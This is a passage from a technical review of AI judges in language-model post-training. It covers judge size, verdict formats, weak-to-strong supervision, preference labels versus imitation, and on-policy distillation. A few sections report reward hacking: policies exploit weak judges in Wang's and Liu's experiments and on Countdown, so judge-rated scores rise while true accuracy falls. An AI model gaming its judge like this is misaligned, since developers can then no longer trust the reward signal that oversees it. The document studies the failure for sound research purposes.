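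| How the judge gave its verdicts | Comparisons the larger judge won | Average advantage of the larger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Critique, then true or false | 7 of 8 | 1.1 points |
| Score from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | 8 of 8 | 1.9 points |
| All criteria in one call | 8 of 8 | 1.9 points |
| True or false, with no critique | 4 of 8 | 0.1 points |
| True or false, then critique | 3 of 8, with one tie | −0.7 points |

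Policies trained with the larger judge usually scored higher, but the format of the verdict could cancel or reverse that advantage. When the verdict came before the critique, both policies scored higher on both science tests if they were trained with the smaller judge. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 41.4 with the smaller judge and 36.6 with the larger one on the first test, and 34.6 and 33.4 on the second. Both differences are well beyond the variation between runs. For Qwen3-1.7B the differences were under a point and could be chance.

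Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it, which can't happen if the verdict comes first. That fits the smaller judge's improvement from 37.1 to 41.4 on the first of those tests, but it doesn't explain why the larger judge's policy fell from 38.3 to 36.6. If each judge uses the format that worked best for it on average, the difference between the judges almost disappears. The smaller judge's policies average 29.7 and 42.1 across the four tests, and the larger judge's average 30.0 and 42.6.

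The evaluator may also have favoured the larger judge, since gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b belong to the same family and may have similar biases. That makes the reversal in science more convincing and the narrow wins elsewhere less so.

### Ties between answers

GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of answers, so even an accurate judge can provide little training signal if it gives many answers the same score. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the tie rate, the share of pairs in a group with identical rewards. For example, if six of eight answers receive 0.8 and the other two receive 0.6 and 0, the six equal scores form 15 of the 28 possible pairs, and the tie rate is 53.6%.

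GRPO turns these rewards into about +0.5 for each of the six top answers, −0.3 for the next and −2.6 for the worst. The policy learns to avoid the worst answer but gets no information about which of the top six is best. If all eight rewards were the same, the policy would learn nothing from that question.

Tie rates don't explain which judge worked better. With the critique first, gpt-oss-20b, the more capable judge, produced fewer ties than Qwen2.5-3B in medicine and slightly more in science. With the verdict first, it produced fewer ties in both subjects but still trained the worse science policies. In the most extreme case, gpt-oss-20b gave bare verdicts on Qwen3-1.7B's medical answers and tied 69.4% of pairs, and 38.8% of groups had no differences at all. The resulting policy still scored as well on the medical tests as the one trained with critiques, where the tie rate was 34.8%. These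 rates cover the first 80 steps of one run, so they may not describe the whole of training.

Zhang and colleagues also measured each judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with the combined verdict of three stronger models, but accuracy predicted the outcome no better. Switching from true-or-false verdicts to 0–10 scores made gpt-oss-20b less accurate in all four settings, but improved the policies trained with it in seven of eight comparisons. The same switch made Qwen2.5-3B more accurate in three of four settings, but improved the policies trained with it in only three of eight comparisons. Choosing the format by accuracy would therefore often have led to worse policies, although the two formats' accuracies aren't strictly comparable because the measure gives partial credit for near misses when the judge uses scores.

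### Why the gaps are small

Some of the gaps are larger than they seem. If Tülu 3's judge comparison did start from 55.7, the weakest judge's labels produced a little over half the gain that the strongest judge's did. In the critique experiment, the model's own judgments produced about three quarters of the gain that GPT-4o's did. Lee and colleagues' small judge came closest, leading to a win rate 18 points above an even split, compared with 21 for the large judge. A developer who pays for a whole training run might care about losing a quarter or half of its benefit, even if the benchmark score changes by less than a point.

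Easy pairs probably explain part of the similarity. Each Tülu 3 pair combines the best of four answers, from models of very different ability, with a worse one. The RISE experiment used a wider gap, taking its pairs from the extremes of 16 answers. If quality followed a bell curve and the judge made no mistakes, the best two would be about three standard deviations above the worst two, compared with 1.1 between two answers picked at random. Most competent judges will agree about pairs that far apart. They disagree more about close pairs, where picking the wrong answer does the policy little harm.

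In Tülu 3, all five judges also rated the same fixed answers, so a stronger judge could rank them differently but couldn't reward anything that none of them contained. Live training removes that limit because the policy can move towards whatever the judge rewards. Zhang and colleagues still found an average advantage of at most two points, so fixed answers can't be the only reason the advantage is small, at least for policies of this size.

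Short training could hide or exaggerate the differences between judges. Tülu 3's comparison used 10,000 prompts, while the final 8-billion-parameter model trained on 271,409 preference pairs. More data should narrow the gap if the weaker judge's errors are random, but not if they come from a consistent bias. We can't predict from the small test whether the gap would grow without knowing which kind of error separates the judges.

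Coarse benchmarks seem more to blame. Most of Tülu 3's 12 tests measure knowledge, mathematics, reasoning or coding, which preference labels barely affect. More than half of the difference between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B came from two tests, IFEval and AlpacaEval 2. An average can also hide a large change on one test. In the 405-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, the entire preference stage raised the average by 2.1 points, from 77.5 to 79.6, while the AlpacaEval score rose by 19.4 points, from 30.4 to 49.8.

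An average can also miss changes in style. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of the four judges it examined preferred longer answers and the fourth did not. Swapping one of these judges for another could noticeably change how a policy writes without changing its score on a mathematics test.

Differences between judges are easier to see when the judge picks answers directly and no training follows. Zhang and colleagues tested this with beam search, in which a policy writes several possible continuations, the judge keeps the most promising, and the policy continues from there. Using Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge instead of gpt-oss-20b raised scores by 2.6 to 10 points in all 12 settings. Two judges of broadly similar size can therefore make very different choices from the same policy's writing. The training experiment used a different pair of judges, so these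 results don't show how much of a better judge's advantage is lost in training.

Some researchers now compare judges by having them select answers instead of using them to train policies. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) acknowledges that training a separate policy with each judge would be the strongest test, but says this would take multiple full training runs. Instead, each judge picked the best of eight creative-writing answers in a knockout tournament, and Claude Sonnet 5 evaluated the winners. The paper's own judge beat one trained with GRPO by 7.6 percentage points and one trained with a simpler form of self-distillation by 2.0. A tournament of eight answers is a much less demanding test than reinforcement learning because the policy never adapts to the judge.

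These training experiments also did not test the conditions where a stronger judge should help most. None used a current frontier judge, and none focused on hard questions where one answer is right and the other only looks right. The small gaps reported so far come mostly from training data closer to ordinary human preferences, where even current judges are hard to tell apart.

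## Judges weaker than the model they train

A developer training the most capable model in existence has no stronger model to use as a judge and must use the policy itself, an earlier copy of it, or a weaker model. Most of the experiments described so far used a judge at least as large as the policy, so they don't show whether a policy can learn from a judge it already outperforms.

### Why a weaker judge can help

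A judge can recognize the better answer even if it couldn't have written it. The policy supplies the answers, and recognizing the better one is often easier than writing it. In the number puzzle Countdown, for example, a player might have to combine some of the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7 to make 19. Finding (7 × 3) − 2 takes some searching, but checking it takes two steps of arithmetic.

Training can also work when the judge makes a fair number of mistakes. Suppose a live judge gives a reward of 1 to the answers it accepts and 0 to the rest, and accepts a share $t$ of correct answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones. Correct answers then receive an average reward of $t$ and wrong ones $f$, so training favours correct answers as long as $t$ is larger. If the judge rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, the average rewards still differ by 0.8. If the errors are random rather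 than consistent, the policy can become more accurate than the verdicts it learned from.

Burns and colleagues named this problem weak-to-strong generalization in 2023. The standard set-up, as *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) describes it, has three models. A weak supervisor learns from correct labels and then labels new examples. A strong student learns from those labels, while a copy of the strong model learns from correct labels and sets the ceiling. Researchers then measure how much of the gap the student has closed:

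$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied this test to preference labels, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervising one with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. A team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents then recovered 0.97 in five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that the best method also recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding.

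Several of the agents' methods weighed the weak labels against what the strong model had already learned. One used the strong model's predictions to estimate which weak labels were likely to be wrong, and corrected them. But the agents could submit unlimited attempts and see each one scored against the correct labels, which a developer with only a weak judge wouldn't have. When Wen and colleagues tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, the score rose by half a point, which is within the noise.

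### A judge with 125 million parameters

The students in that study only learned to predict which answer was better. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained policies that write answers. Their judge was OPT-125M, a 2022 model with 125 million parameters, and their policies had between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters.

Tao and Li split Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue into two parts. They trained the judge on the human labels in one part, using SFT and then DPO. The judge then labelled the other part without using its human labels. A model trained with DPO has an implicit reward, so the judge preferred whichever answer had gained more probability relative to its reference model. They then trained each policy to imitate the judge's preferred answers, followed by DPO on the judge's labels. For comparison, they trained the same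 policies on the human labels for the same pairs.

Policies trained on the judge's labels scored as well as those trained on human labels, according to a separate reward model. For the 1.3-billion-parameter policy, the average score rose from 2.2 before any fine-tuning to 4.84 with the judge's labels and 4.63 with human labels. Over five random splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67 respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The pattern held for the larger OPT policies, for policies built from Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, and on a second dataset of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 chose each kind of policy about equally often, but with only 100 prompts per comparison, this test could easily have missed a difference of several points.

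This is odd, because the judge agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. Tao and Li checked whether the policy could simply tolerate that much noise by training it on human labels that they had flipped at random to the same rate of agreement:

| Labels for the 1.3-billion-parameter policy | Agreement with human labels | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 100% | 4.63 |
| The judge's labels | 60.6% | 4.84 |
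| Human labels with random flips | 60.6% | 3.91 |
| The judge's labels, only where it disagreed with people | 0% | 4.01 |
| Reversed human labels on a random set of pairs | 0% | 1.53 |

The judge's labels did far better than labels with the same rate of random errors. Its errors fell mostly on pairs where the two answers were about equally good. The evaluating reward model scored the answers that people preferred 1.52 points higher than the ones they rejected, and the judge's preferred answers 1.23 points higher. Random errors at the same rate would have cut the difference to $(2 \times 0.606 - 1) \times 1.52$, or about 0.32. The judge therefore preserved about four fifths of the quality difference, which label accuracy alone does not measure.

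When the judge disagreed with people, the reward model scored the judge's choice higher in 44.3% of cases, so by that standard some of the disagreements weren't errors by the judge. The human choice still scored higher more often, so the result doesn't support the claim that the judge was better than people.

### Task training against general capability

Tao and Li also compared four judges using the 1.3-billion-parameter policy. The results with OPT-125M, the only judge smaller than the policy, were nearly the same as with OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B. They were worse with GPT-4, by far the most capable of the four.

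However, the three smaller judges were trained on human labels from the same dataset, while GPT-4 had only a prompt and could not learn how these annotators weighed helpfulness against harmlessness. The comparison therefore mixes general capability with fit to the task, and GPT-4's worse result mostly suggests that fit matters a great deal. Comparing the three trained judges with each other is a fairer test of size, and among them a 64-fold increase in parameters made almost no difference. This is consistent with other judges trained on human labels, whose accuracy also rises slowly with size.

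It also means the weak judge extended a set of human labels rather than replacing them. The set can be fairly small, since the policy did almost as well when the judge had trained on a sixteenth of the data, about 6,000 labelled pairs. But a developer with no labels for the task couldn't reproduce the result with an untrained model of this size.

A later test of the same method, in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, had less favourable results. With OPT-125M as the judge, label accuracy was 52.1% on the combined dialogue data. Averaged over four sizes of OPT policy, training on the weak labels worked slightly better than training on human labels for dialogue and about five points worse for summaries. The judges in this test learned from 30% of the data, and other training settings also differed, so it isn't an exact replication.

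### Weighting labels by confidence

If a weak judge errs mainly on close pairs, giving those pairs less influence should help. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* does this by training a small model to score each answer and multiplying each pair's loss by a confidence weight:

$$C = 2\,\sigma(s_{w} - s_{l}) - 1$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the judge's scores for the answer it prefers and the one it rejects. Equal scores give a weight of zero. A gap of 0.2 gives a weight of about 0.10 and a gap of 2 gives about 0.76, so the pair with the clearer preference counts nearly eight times as much.

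The judges were OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the policies had between 1.3 and 14 billion parameters. A reward model measured how often each policy's answer beat the fine-tuned model's. These are averages over four policy sizes in each family:

| Labels | OPT, dialogue | OPT, summaries | Qwen, dialogue | Qwen, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 59.9% | 55.2% | 67.3% | 58.1% |
| Weak judge, Tao and Li's method | 61.2% | 50.0% | 68.1% | 58.7% |
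| Weak judge, weighted by confidence | 64.8% | 58.2% | 73.1% | 63.4% |

Part of the improvement over Tao and Li's method comes from a better judge. Training the same OPT-125M to output a score raised its accuracy on the combined dialogue data from 52.1% to 63.8%. Selecting pairs by the judge's confidence also helps, even with the same judge. Training on only the 30% of pairs where the judge was most confident gave a small OPT policy an average of 70.0%, compared with 66.7% when training on all the pairs. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, the averages were 66.9% and 60.8%.

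The main result is that the method needs few human labels. With a judge trained on 30% of the labels, the weighted method beat DPO on the full human-labelled dataset in seven of eight comparisons. With 20%, it was still ahead by 70.3% to 69.7%, but that margin means little because each figure comes from one training run, and scores for what looks like the same policy trained on human labels differ by as much as nine points between the paper's experiments.

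The human labels were also at a disadvantage, because every human-labelled pair had equal weight, including the close ones, while the weak judge's close pairs had little. A fairer comparison would apply the same weights to the human labels. Without that comparison, the experiment is good evidence for giving unclear pairs less weight, but weaker evidence that a small judge's labels are better than people's.

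### A judge that is worse at the task

In these experiments the judge was smaller than the policy but had been trained to judge. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, instead used a large general model that was worse than the policy at the task itself. The task was the qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a contest in solving integrals. GPT-4o, the judge, scored 42% on it. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's outputs, started at 50%.

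GPT-4o marked each of the policy's answers correct or incorrect without seeing a reference solution, and GRPO used those verdicts as rewards. The policy reached 67% on an exam with only 20 problems, a gain of three or four problems. It was still improving when the researchers stopped training because of the cost of calling GPT-4o.

Integration suits this kind of training unusually well. Finding the integral of $xe^x$ takes some insight, but anyone who knows the rules of differentiation can confirm that the derivative of $(x-1)e^x$ is $xe^x$. GPT-4o may therefore have been better than the policy at checking integrals even though it was worse at solving them. The result shows that a judge does not have to be better than the policy at solving problems, but it does not establish the broader claim that a less capable model can supervise a more capable one.

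Simonds and colleagues also had a plain Qwen 2.5 7B judge its own answers, with a frozen copy judging the copy being trained. On simpler integrals, the judge accepted wrong answers and rejected correct ones at a rate of about 10%, but the trained copy still improved. Its score on the exam reached 43%, which the paper describes as an 8% improvement, and then levelled off. The researchers attribute the plateau to the judge being frozen.

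On Countdown, self-judging with the most explicit of four prompts worked about as well as an exact checking program, with gains of roughly 20% either way. With the other three prompts, the policy found answers that the judge wrongly accepted, and its true performance suffered. GPT-4o as the judge was much less sensitive to the prompt. A small judge can therefore work, but somebody has to find the right prompt, which in this case meant comparing the judge with the checking program.

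### Critiques in place of verdicts

A weak model might be more useful if it gives comments instead of verdicts. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the weak model comments on the strong model's answer, and the strong model decides how to revise it. A comment such as "check the boundary case" can help even if the critic couldn't solve the problem.

Critiques from the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini raised Phi-4's accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 61.6% to 72.1% without any training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. On a set of 60 competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-1.7B, which solved 40% of them, helped Qwen3-8B improve from 71.7% to 75.0%, or two more problems.

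Much of the gain on IFEval probably comes from having a second try, though Jin and colleagues didn't test revision without a critique. When they reused critiques that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one, the IFEval score still rose to 68.3%. On GPQA Diamond, such critiques lowered the chance that at least one of four attempts was correct from 74.8% to 68.2%.

To build the benefit into the policy, Jin and colleagues trained it to produce the same word probabilities without a critique as it did with one. IFEval accuracy rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. Accuracy on held-out science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

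The training kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct, so it relied on both the weak critic and an outside check of correctness. A developer with such a check could use it directly as the reward. The method would be more useful for supervising stronger models if it worked without one, but these experiments don't test whether it does.

### Where weaker judges fail

A judge is little help when checking an answer is as hard as producing it. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies with GRPO on school mathematics problems, using only a judge's verdict as the reward. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. Checking the total means doing the sum again, but Wang's judges had to answer yes or no without reasoning.

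One judge, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than the 1.5-billion-parameter policy it trained. Before training, at a threshold where the judge accepted 80% of correct answers, it also accepted 55% of wrong ones. By the last 50 of 150 training steps, it accepted 99% of wrong answers, and the policy's accuracy had fallen from 61% to 46.5%. Rewarding the same policy for correct answers instead raised its accuracy by about five points.

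Being smaller than the policy doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since a judge the same size as the policy did just as badly and even the 7-billion-parameter judge produced no improvement. Wang also cautions that Qwen3-0.6B solved the problems nearly as well as the policy, so this isn't a clean test of a weaker judge. A 2026 paper by Kenton and colleagues, which proposes debate to help the judge, comes closer to one. According to Wang, it found that policies exploited a judge weaker than themselves sooner when the researchers weakened it further. On open-ended tasks, Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with 1.7-billion-parameter judges kept earning higher scores from those judges, while their scores from the gold-standard judge eventually fell.

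A judge trained on a fixed dataset can also fail on answers unlike those in the dataset. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* used its 0.5-billion-parameter judge to label fresh answers from a 3-billion-parameter policy during training. The policy beat its starting model 55.1% of the time on dialogue and 46.2% on summaries. When a ready-made reward model, also of 0.5 billion parameters, did the labeling, the policy won 85.3% and 66.9% of the time. The two judges were the same size, so the gap more likely came from their training data. The weak judge had seen only the dataset's answers, and the policy's own answers were quite different.

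Confidence weights offer limited protection against a judge that is consistently wrong. They reduce the influence of pairs on which the judge has low confidence, but a judge that has learned the wrong preference can have high confidence in it. In another experiment from the same paper, the researchers added harmful examples with reversed labels to the judge's training data. As the share of these examples rose from 5% to 20%, the policy's harmlessness score fell from 69.3% to 65.1% with the weights and from 70.1% to 62.2% without them.

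## Labels from a stronger model or answers written by it

A developer can use a stronger model to judge the policy's answers or to write answers for the policy to imitate. The case for a stronger judge assumes that labelling is a good use of the model. Sharma and colleagues tested this assumption by using GPT-4 for both tasks on the same prompts, and the policies improved at least as much from training on its answers as from training on its labels.

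### GPT-4 as judge and as teacher

The prompts were about 46,000 single-turn requests from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations in which GPT-3.5 had written the answers. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 and Claude answer the same prompts. They then trained models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families using these recipes:

- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts
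- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on GPT-4's labels for the other 90%
- SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts
- SFT on GPT-4's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on GPT-4's labels for the other 90%

Llama 7B did almost as well after SFT on a tenth of the answers as after SFT on all of them, so reserving 90% of the prompts for labels did little harm. For each labelled prompt, GPT-4 compared one answer from the teacher with one from the fine-tuned policy. The researchers chose these mixed pairs because they wanted to test the labels at their most effective, and mixed pairs trained better policies than the usual pairs sampled from the policy alone. They measured the results with AlpacaEval, in which an evaluator compares the policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

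For most base models, training on GPT-4's labels raised the win rate by more than 10 points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, though Llama 7B gained much less. But SFT on GPT-4's answers alone matched or beat this result for every base model, and adding GPT-4's labels after that SFT helped little or not at all. The pattern was similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that AI labels help mainly when the judge is stronger than the teacher, the model that wrote the answers used for supervised fine-tuning. A large gain from a strong judge's labels may therefore reflect how weak those answers were.

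### What labels cannot supply

When GPT-3.5 was the teacher, GPT-4 chose between a GPT-3.5 answer and the policy's imitation of one, so the data contained no answers written by GPT-4.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple bandit model, in which the policy makes a single choice and receives a reward. Among 100 possible answers, the teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile of quality and the policy's on the 40th. One copy of the policy imitates 500,000 of the teacher's answers. Another learns from preference labels on 500,000 pairs of its own answers. The labels come from the true reward, so no stronger judge could improve on them, yet the copy that imitates the teacher still gets a higher reward. The copy trained on labels improves, but its data contains hardly any answers as good as the teacher's.

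Suppose a policy has three possible answers, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and produces them with probabilities 0.60, 0.399 and 0.001. Its expected reward is 0.20. If a teacher produces the same answers with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, its expected reward is 0.75, and so is that of a policy that imitates it perfectly.

Training on a reward instead multiplies each of the policy's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales them. At $\beta = 0.25$, the weights are 0.60, 2.95 and 0.05. The policy now gives the middling answer 82% of the time and the best one 1.5% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.42. It needs a $\beta$ below about 0.083 to overtake the teacher:

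| $\beta$ | Chance of the best answer | Expected reward | Expected reward if one bad answer is overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5% | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 27% | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The last column adds a worthless answer that the policy also produces once in a thousand attempts, and that the reward model mistakenly scores at 1.2. At $\beta = 0.25$ the mistake barely matters. At $\beta = 0.05$ the policy gives the worthless answer 98% of the time. A low $\beta$ can turn a rare good answer into a common one, but it does the same for a rare mistake by the judge. A more accurate judge helps here because it makes a low $\beta$ safer to use. (The right $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards, so these values don't carry over to real training runs.)

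Accurate labels can't make up for poor coverage, where coverage means the probability the policy already gives to good answers. If the best answer started at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, even exact rewards at $\beta = 0.05$ would raise its probability to only 5%, and the expected reward would be 0.53. An answer that started at zero would stay at zero. Coverage also limits which answers the judge gets to compare. If an answer has a probability of one in a thousand, only about one in 500 pairs sampled from the policy would contain it.

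Another experiment fits this explanation less well. Sharma and colleagues swapped the preference data of two base models, so that each trained on pairs built from the other's answers:

| Base model | Win rate with Llama 7B's pairs | Win rate with Mistral 7B's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

The standard errors are 1.6 to 1.8 points, so the differences between datasets could be chance, but the differences between base models are over 20 points. If poor answers were the only thing holding Llama 7B back, Mistral's answers should have helped it more. The researchers suggest that the base model's internal representations limit how much it can learn from preferences. The swap may also have been small, since it changed only one answer in each pair if GPT-3.5 still wrote the other, as in the main experiments.

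### How far the result reaches

These experiments used the 2023 versions of GPT-4 and Claude, whose answers were far better than anything a 7-billion-parameter policy could write at the time. The policies also trained on fixed pairs, so as they improved, their better answers were never labeled. Sharma and colleagues tried live reinforcement learning on Mistral 7B, using a reward model that matched GPT-4's labels 84% of the time. The win rate rose by at most 3.4 points, compared with 14.4 for DPO and roughly 20 for imitating GPT-4. The researchers suspect that their limited computing budget reduced the gains from the live runs, so this is weak evidence against live training.

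GPT-4 both provided the preference labels and evaluated the trained policies. This should have favoured the policies trained on its labels, which makes their failure to win more surprising. However, a policy that imitates GPT-4's answers also picks up its style, which GPT-4 may prefer as an evaluator.

### The information in a label

Imitation also has an advantage in how much each example can teach. A label has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information, and less when the outcome is predictable. If the judge prefers the teacher's answer 90% of the time, the average label carries

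$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

This could help explain why GPT-4's labels added so little when GPT-4 was also the teacher. If it nearly always preferred its own answer to the policy's imitation, nearly all of its labels could have been predicted in advance.

An answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ carries $-\log_2 \pi(y|x)$ bits for a policy that would have produced it with probability $\pi(y|x)$. For example, an answer of 200 tokens (the words or word fragments that a model writes one at a time) carries 200 bits if the policy would have chosen each token with probability one half. By this count, the roughly 41,000 labels in the experiment together contain no more information than about 200 such answers.

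Most of those 200 bits concern wording, though, while the label's one bit is about quality. Still, one bit is very little information. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) makes a similar point about pass-or-fail rewards for programs, which show that a program is wrong but not where or why. The problem may be worst for small policies. *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Ko and colleagues, 2025) argues that win-or-lose labels are often insufficient for them. DPO consistently gave better results when it also used a teacher's estimates of how valuable each partial answer was.

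Counting bits of information can't settle the choice between labels and written answers, because by that measure reinforcement learning should work much worse than it does. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from this puzzle.

### Scoring every word of the policy's own answers

The choice between labels and answers has become less stark since 2024. In on-policy distillation, the policy writes the answer and the stronger model scores every token of it. The score compares the probabilities that the two models gave to the token $y_t$, given the prompt $x$ and everything written so far:

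$$a_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t|x,y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})$$

If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is −2.3 and training makes the token less likely. If the policy gives it 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the score is +0.7. The scores approach zero as the policy's probabilities approach the teacher's.

Having the teacher score each token of the policy's own answers addresses a weakness of ordinary imitation. A policy that learns only from a teacher's answers never practises recovering from mistakes the teacher doesn't make, so one early error can lead it further off course. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), published by Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells model-training services, gives an example in which the policy is asked about ice cubes in a frying pan. The policy treats the question as pure arithmetic and overlooks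 that the ice will melt. The teacher's scores penalize the tokens where the reasoning goes wrong but not the final answer, which follows predictably from what came before, whereas a preference label would have penalized every token equally.

On-policy distillation also takes little computing, because the teacher only has to read an answer once, which takes far less than writing one. Thinking Machines cites Qwen3 results in which a model that had already learned from a teacher's answers scored 55.0% on a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised that score to 67.6% in 17,920 processor-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

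Coverage still matters because the teacher can only score what the policy writes. Thinking Machines therefore usually starts with SFT, which can teach the policy to produce tokens it otherwise never would. In the three-answer example, on-policy distillation would also bring the policy only as far as the teacher's 0.75.

Scoring more tokens doesn't always improve the student more, either. In *DIAL-OPD* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters learned mathematics from one with 4 billion. It reached 30.2% accuracy when the teacher scored every token and 38.4% when the teacher scored a random 80% of them. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) reports that scoring one token per answer can work better than scoring all of them, if it is the token with the most extreme score. One explanation is that correcting an early mistake changes everything that follows,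 so scores for the rest of the original answer are largely of little use.

The strongest teacher is not always the most useful. *OPD Before RL* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with teachers of 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On medical and science questions, moving to the 14-billion-parameter teacher improved the best score, and moving from there to the 32-billion-parameter teacher helped less. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that a higher-scoring teacher helps only if its reasoning is compatible with the policy's and it offers abilities that the policy hasn't already met in training.

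### Comparisons with preference training

Most tests of on-policy distillation compare it with reinforcement learning on mathematics, where the reward usually comes from checking the final answer. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which describes a 30-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, has a direct comparison with preference training. The judge was a version of Qwen3-235B that NVIDIA had trained to compare answers. The scores come from ArenaHard v2, a benchmark of difficult chat requests:

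| Training | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| Preference training | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| Preference training | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Distillation did better than preference training on hard prompts and equally well on creative writing, in about a third of the steps (52 instead of 160). With the batch sizes that *Nemotron-Cascade 2* gives for its main recipes, distillation would use about 27,000 answers and preference training about 328,000. In preference training, a very large judge also compared every pair among the 16 answers to each prompt, with written reasoning for each of the 120 comparisons.

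But one of the three teachers had already gone through preference training, starting from the same fine-tuned model. The distilled policy was therefore partly imitating the results of earlier training with a judge, and the table leaves out the compute used for that training. The other two teachers specialized in mathematics and in a mix of skills such as tool use, which may account for the better score on hard prompts. The experiment is good evidence that distillation can pass on the results of preference training with little compute, but it doesn't test whether Qwen3-235B would have been more useful as a teacher than as a judge.

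Preference training added about 9 points on hard prompts and 31 on creative writing, even though NVIDIA's SFT data already included millions of chat answers from gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, and Qwen3-235B was also the basis for the judge. This complicates the 2024 conclusion that labels add little once the SFT answers come from a model as strong as the judge. The policy's training on fresh answers throughout or the judge's special training could explain the difference. Some of the gain may also have been recovery, if the starting checkpoint had already been trained on precise instructions, which can lower ArenaHard scores.

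Developers now commonly use both methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate specialist for each field, such as mathematics or coding, with SFT and then GRPO, then combining them into one model with on-policy distillation. Distillation copies the better behaviour found through reinforcement learning. NVIDIA also used both, running about 30 more steps of preference training after distillation.

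Models that learn from a stronger model can fall short of models trained through a longer process. In *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026), small translation models that learned from a 12-billion-parameter teacher came close to the project's main models of the same sizes but did not consistently match them.

### When labels should still win

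Labels are most useful when the policy can already produce excellent answers but does so too rarely. In the three-answer example, an accurate reward takes the policy to 0.99, well above the teacher's 0.75, because the judge recognizes the best answer every time even if it would write that answer only 60% of the time. Small policies were rarely in this position in 2023, but current policies are much more likely to be, especially on tasks where checking is easier than writing.

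A teacher's probabilities also measure quality imperfectly. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared them with verdicts based on a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail criteria. The rubric verdicts tracked correctness better, since a teacher can give high probability to fluent but flawed reasoning and low probability to a correct solution in an unfamiliar style. Policies trained on the rubric at first became more like the teacher, then kept improving as their wording diverged from the teacher's.

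A confidently wrong teacher can harm the policy by pushing it towards the same mistake at every token. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) checks whether the teacher is reliable on each prompt before using its scores. This check improved the performance of policies with 4 and 35 billion parameters in mathematics, coding and instruction-following.

Practical limits sometimes decide the choice. On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probability for each token, which many companies don't provide for their best models. The teacher and student may also split text into different tokens, which prevents a direct comparison, although *CTPD* (2026) offers a way to align them. A judge only has to read the text and give a verdict, so almost any model can serve as one.

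A developer whose policy is already the strongest model available has no better teacher to copy. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) shows that a verdict can provide more than one bit of guidance even without such a teacher. The policy answers a question, receives a verdict on whether the answer was right, and uses it to revise the answer. Training then treats the reviser's probabilities as the teacher's, which identifies the tokens where the original answer went wrong. The method beat GRPO for the same number of generated answers, but it still depends on correct verdicts.

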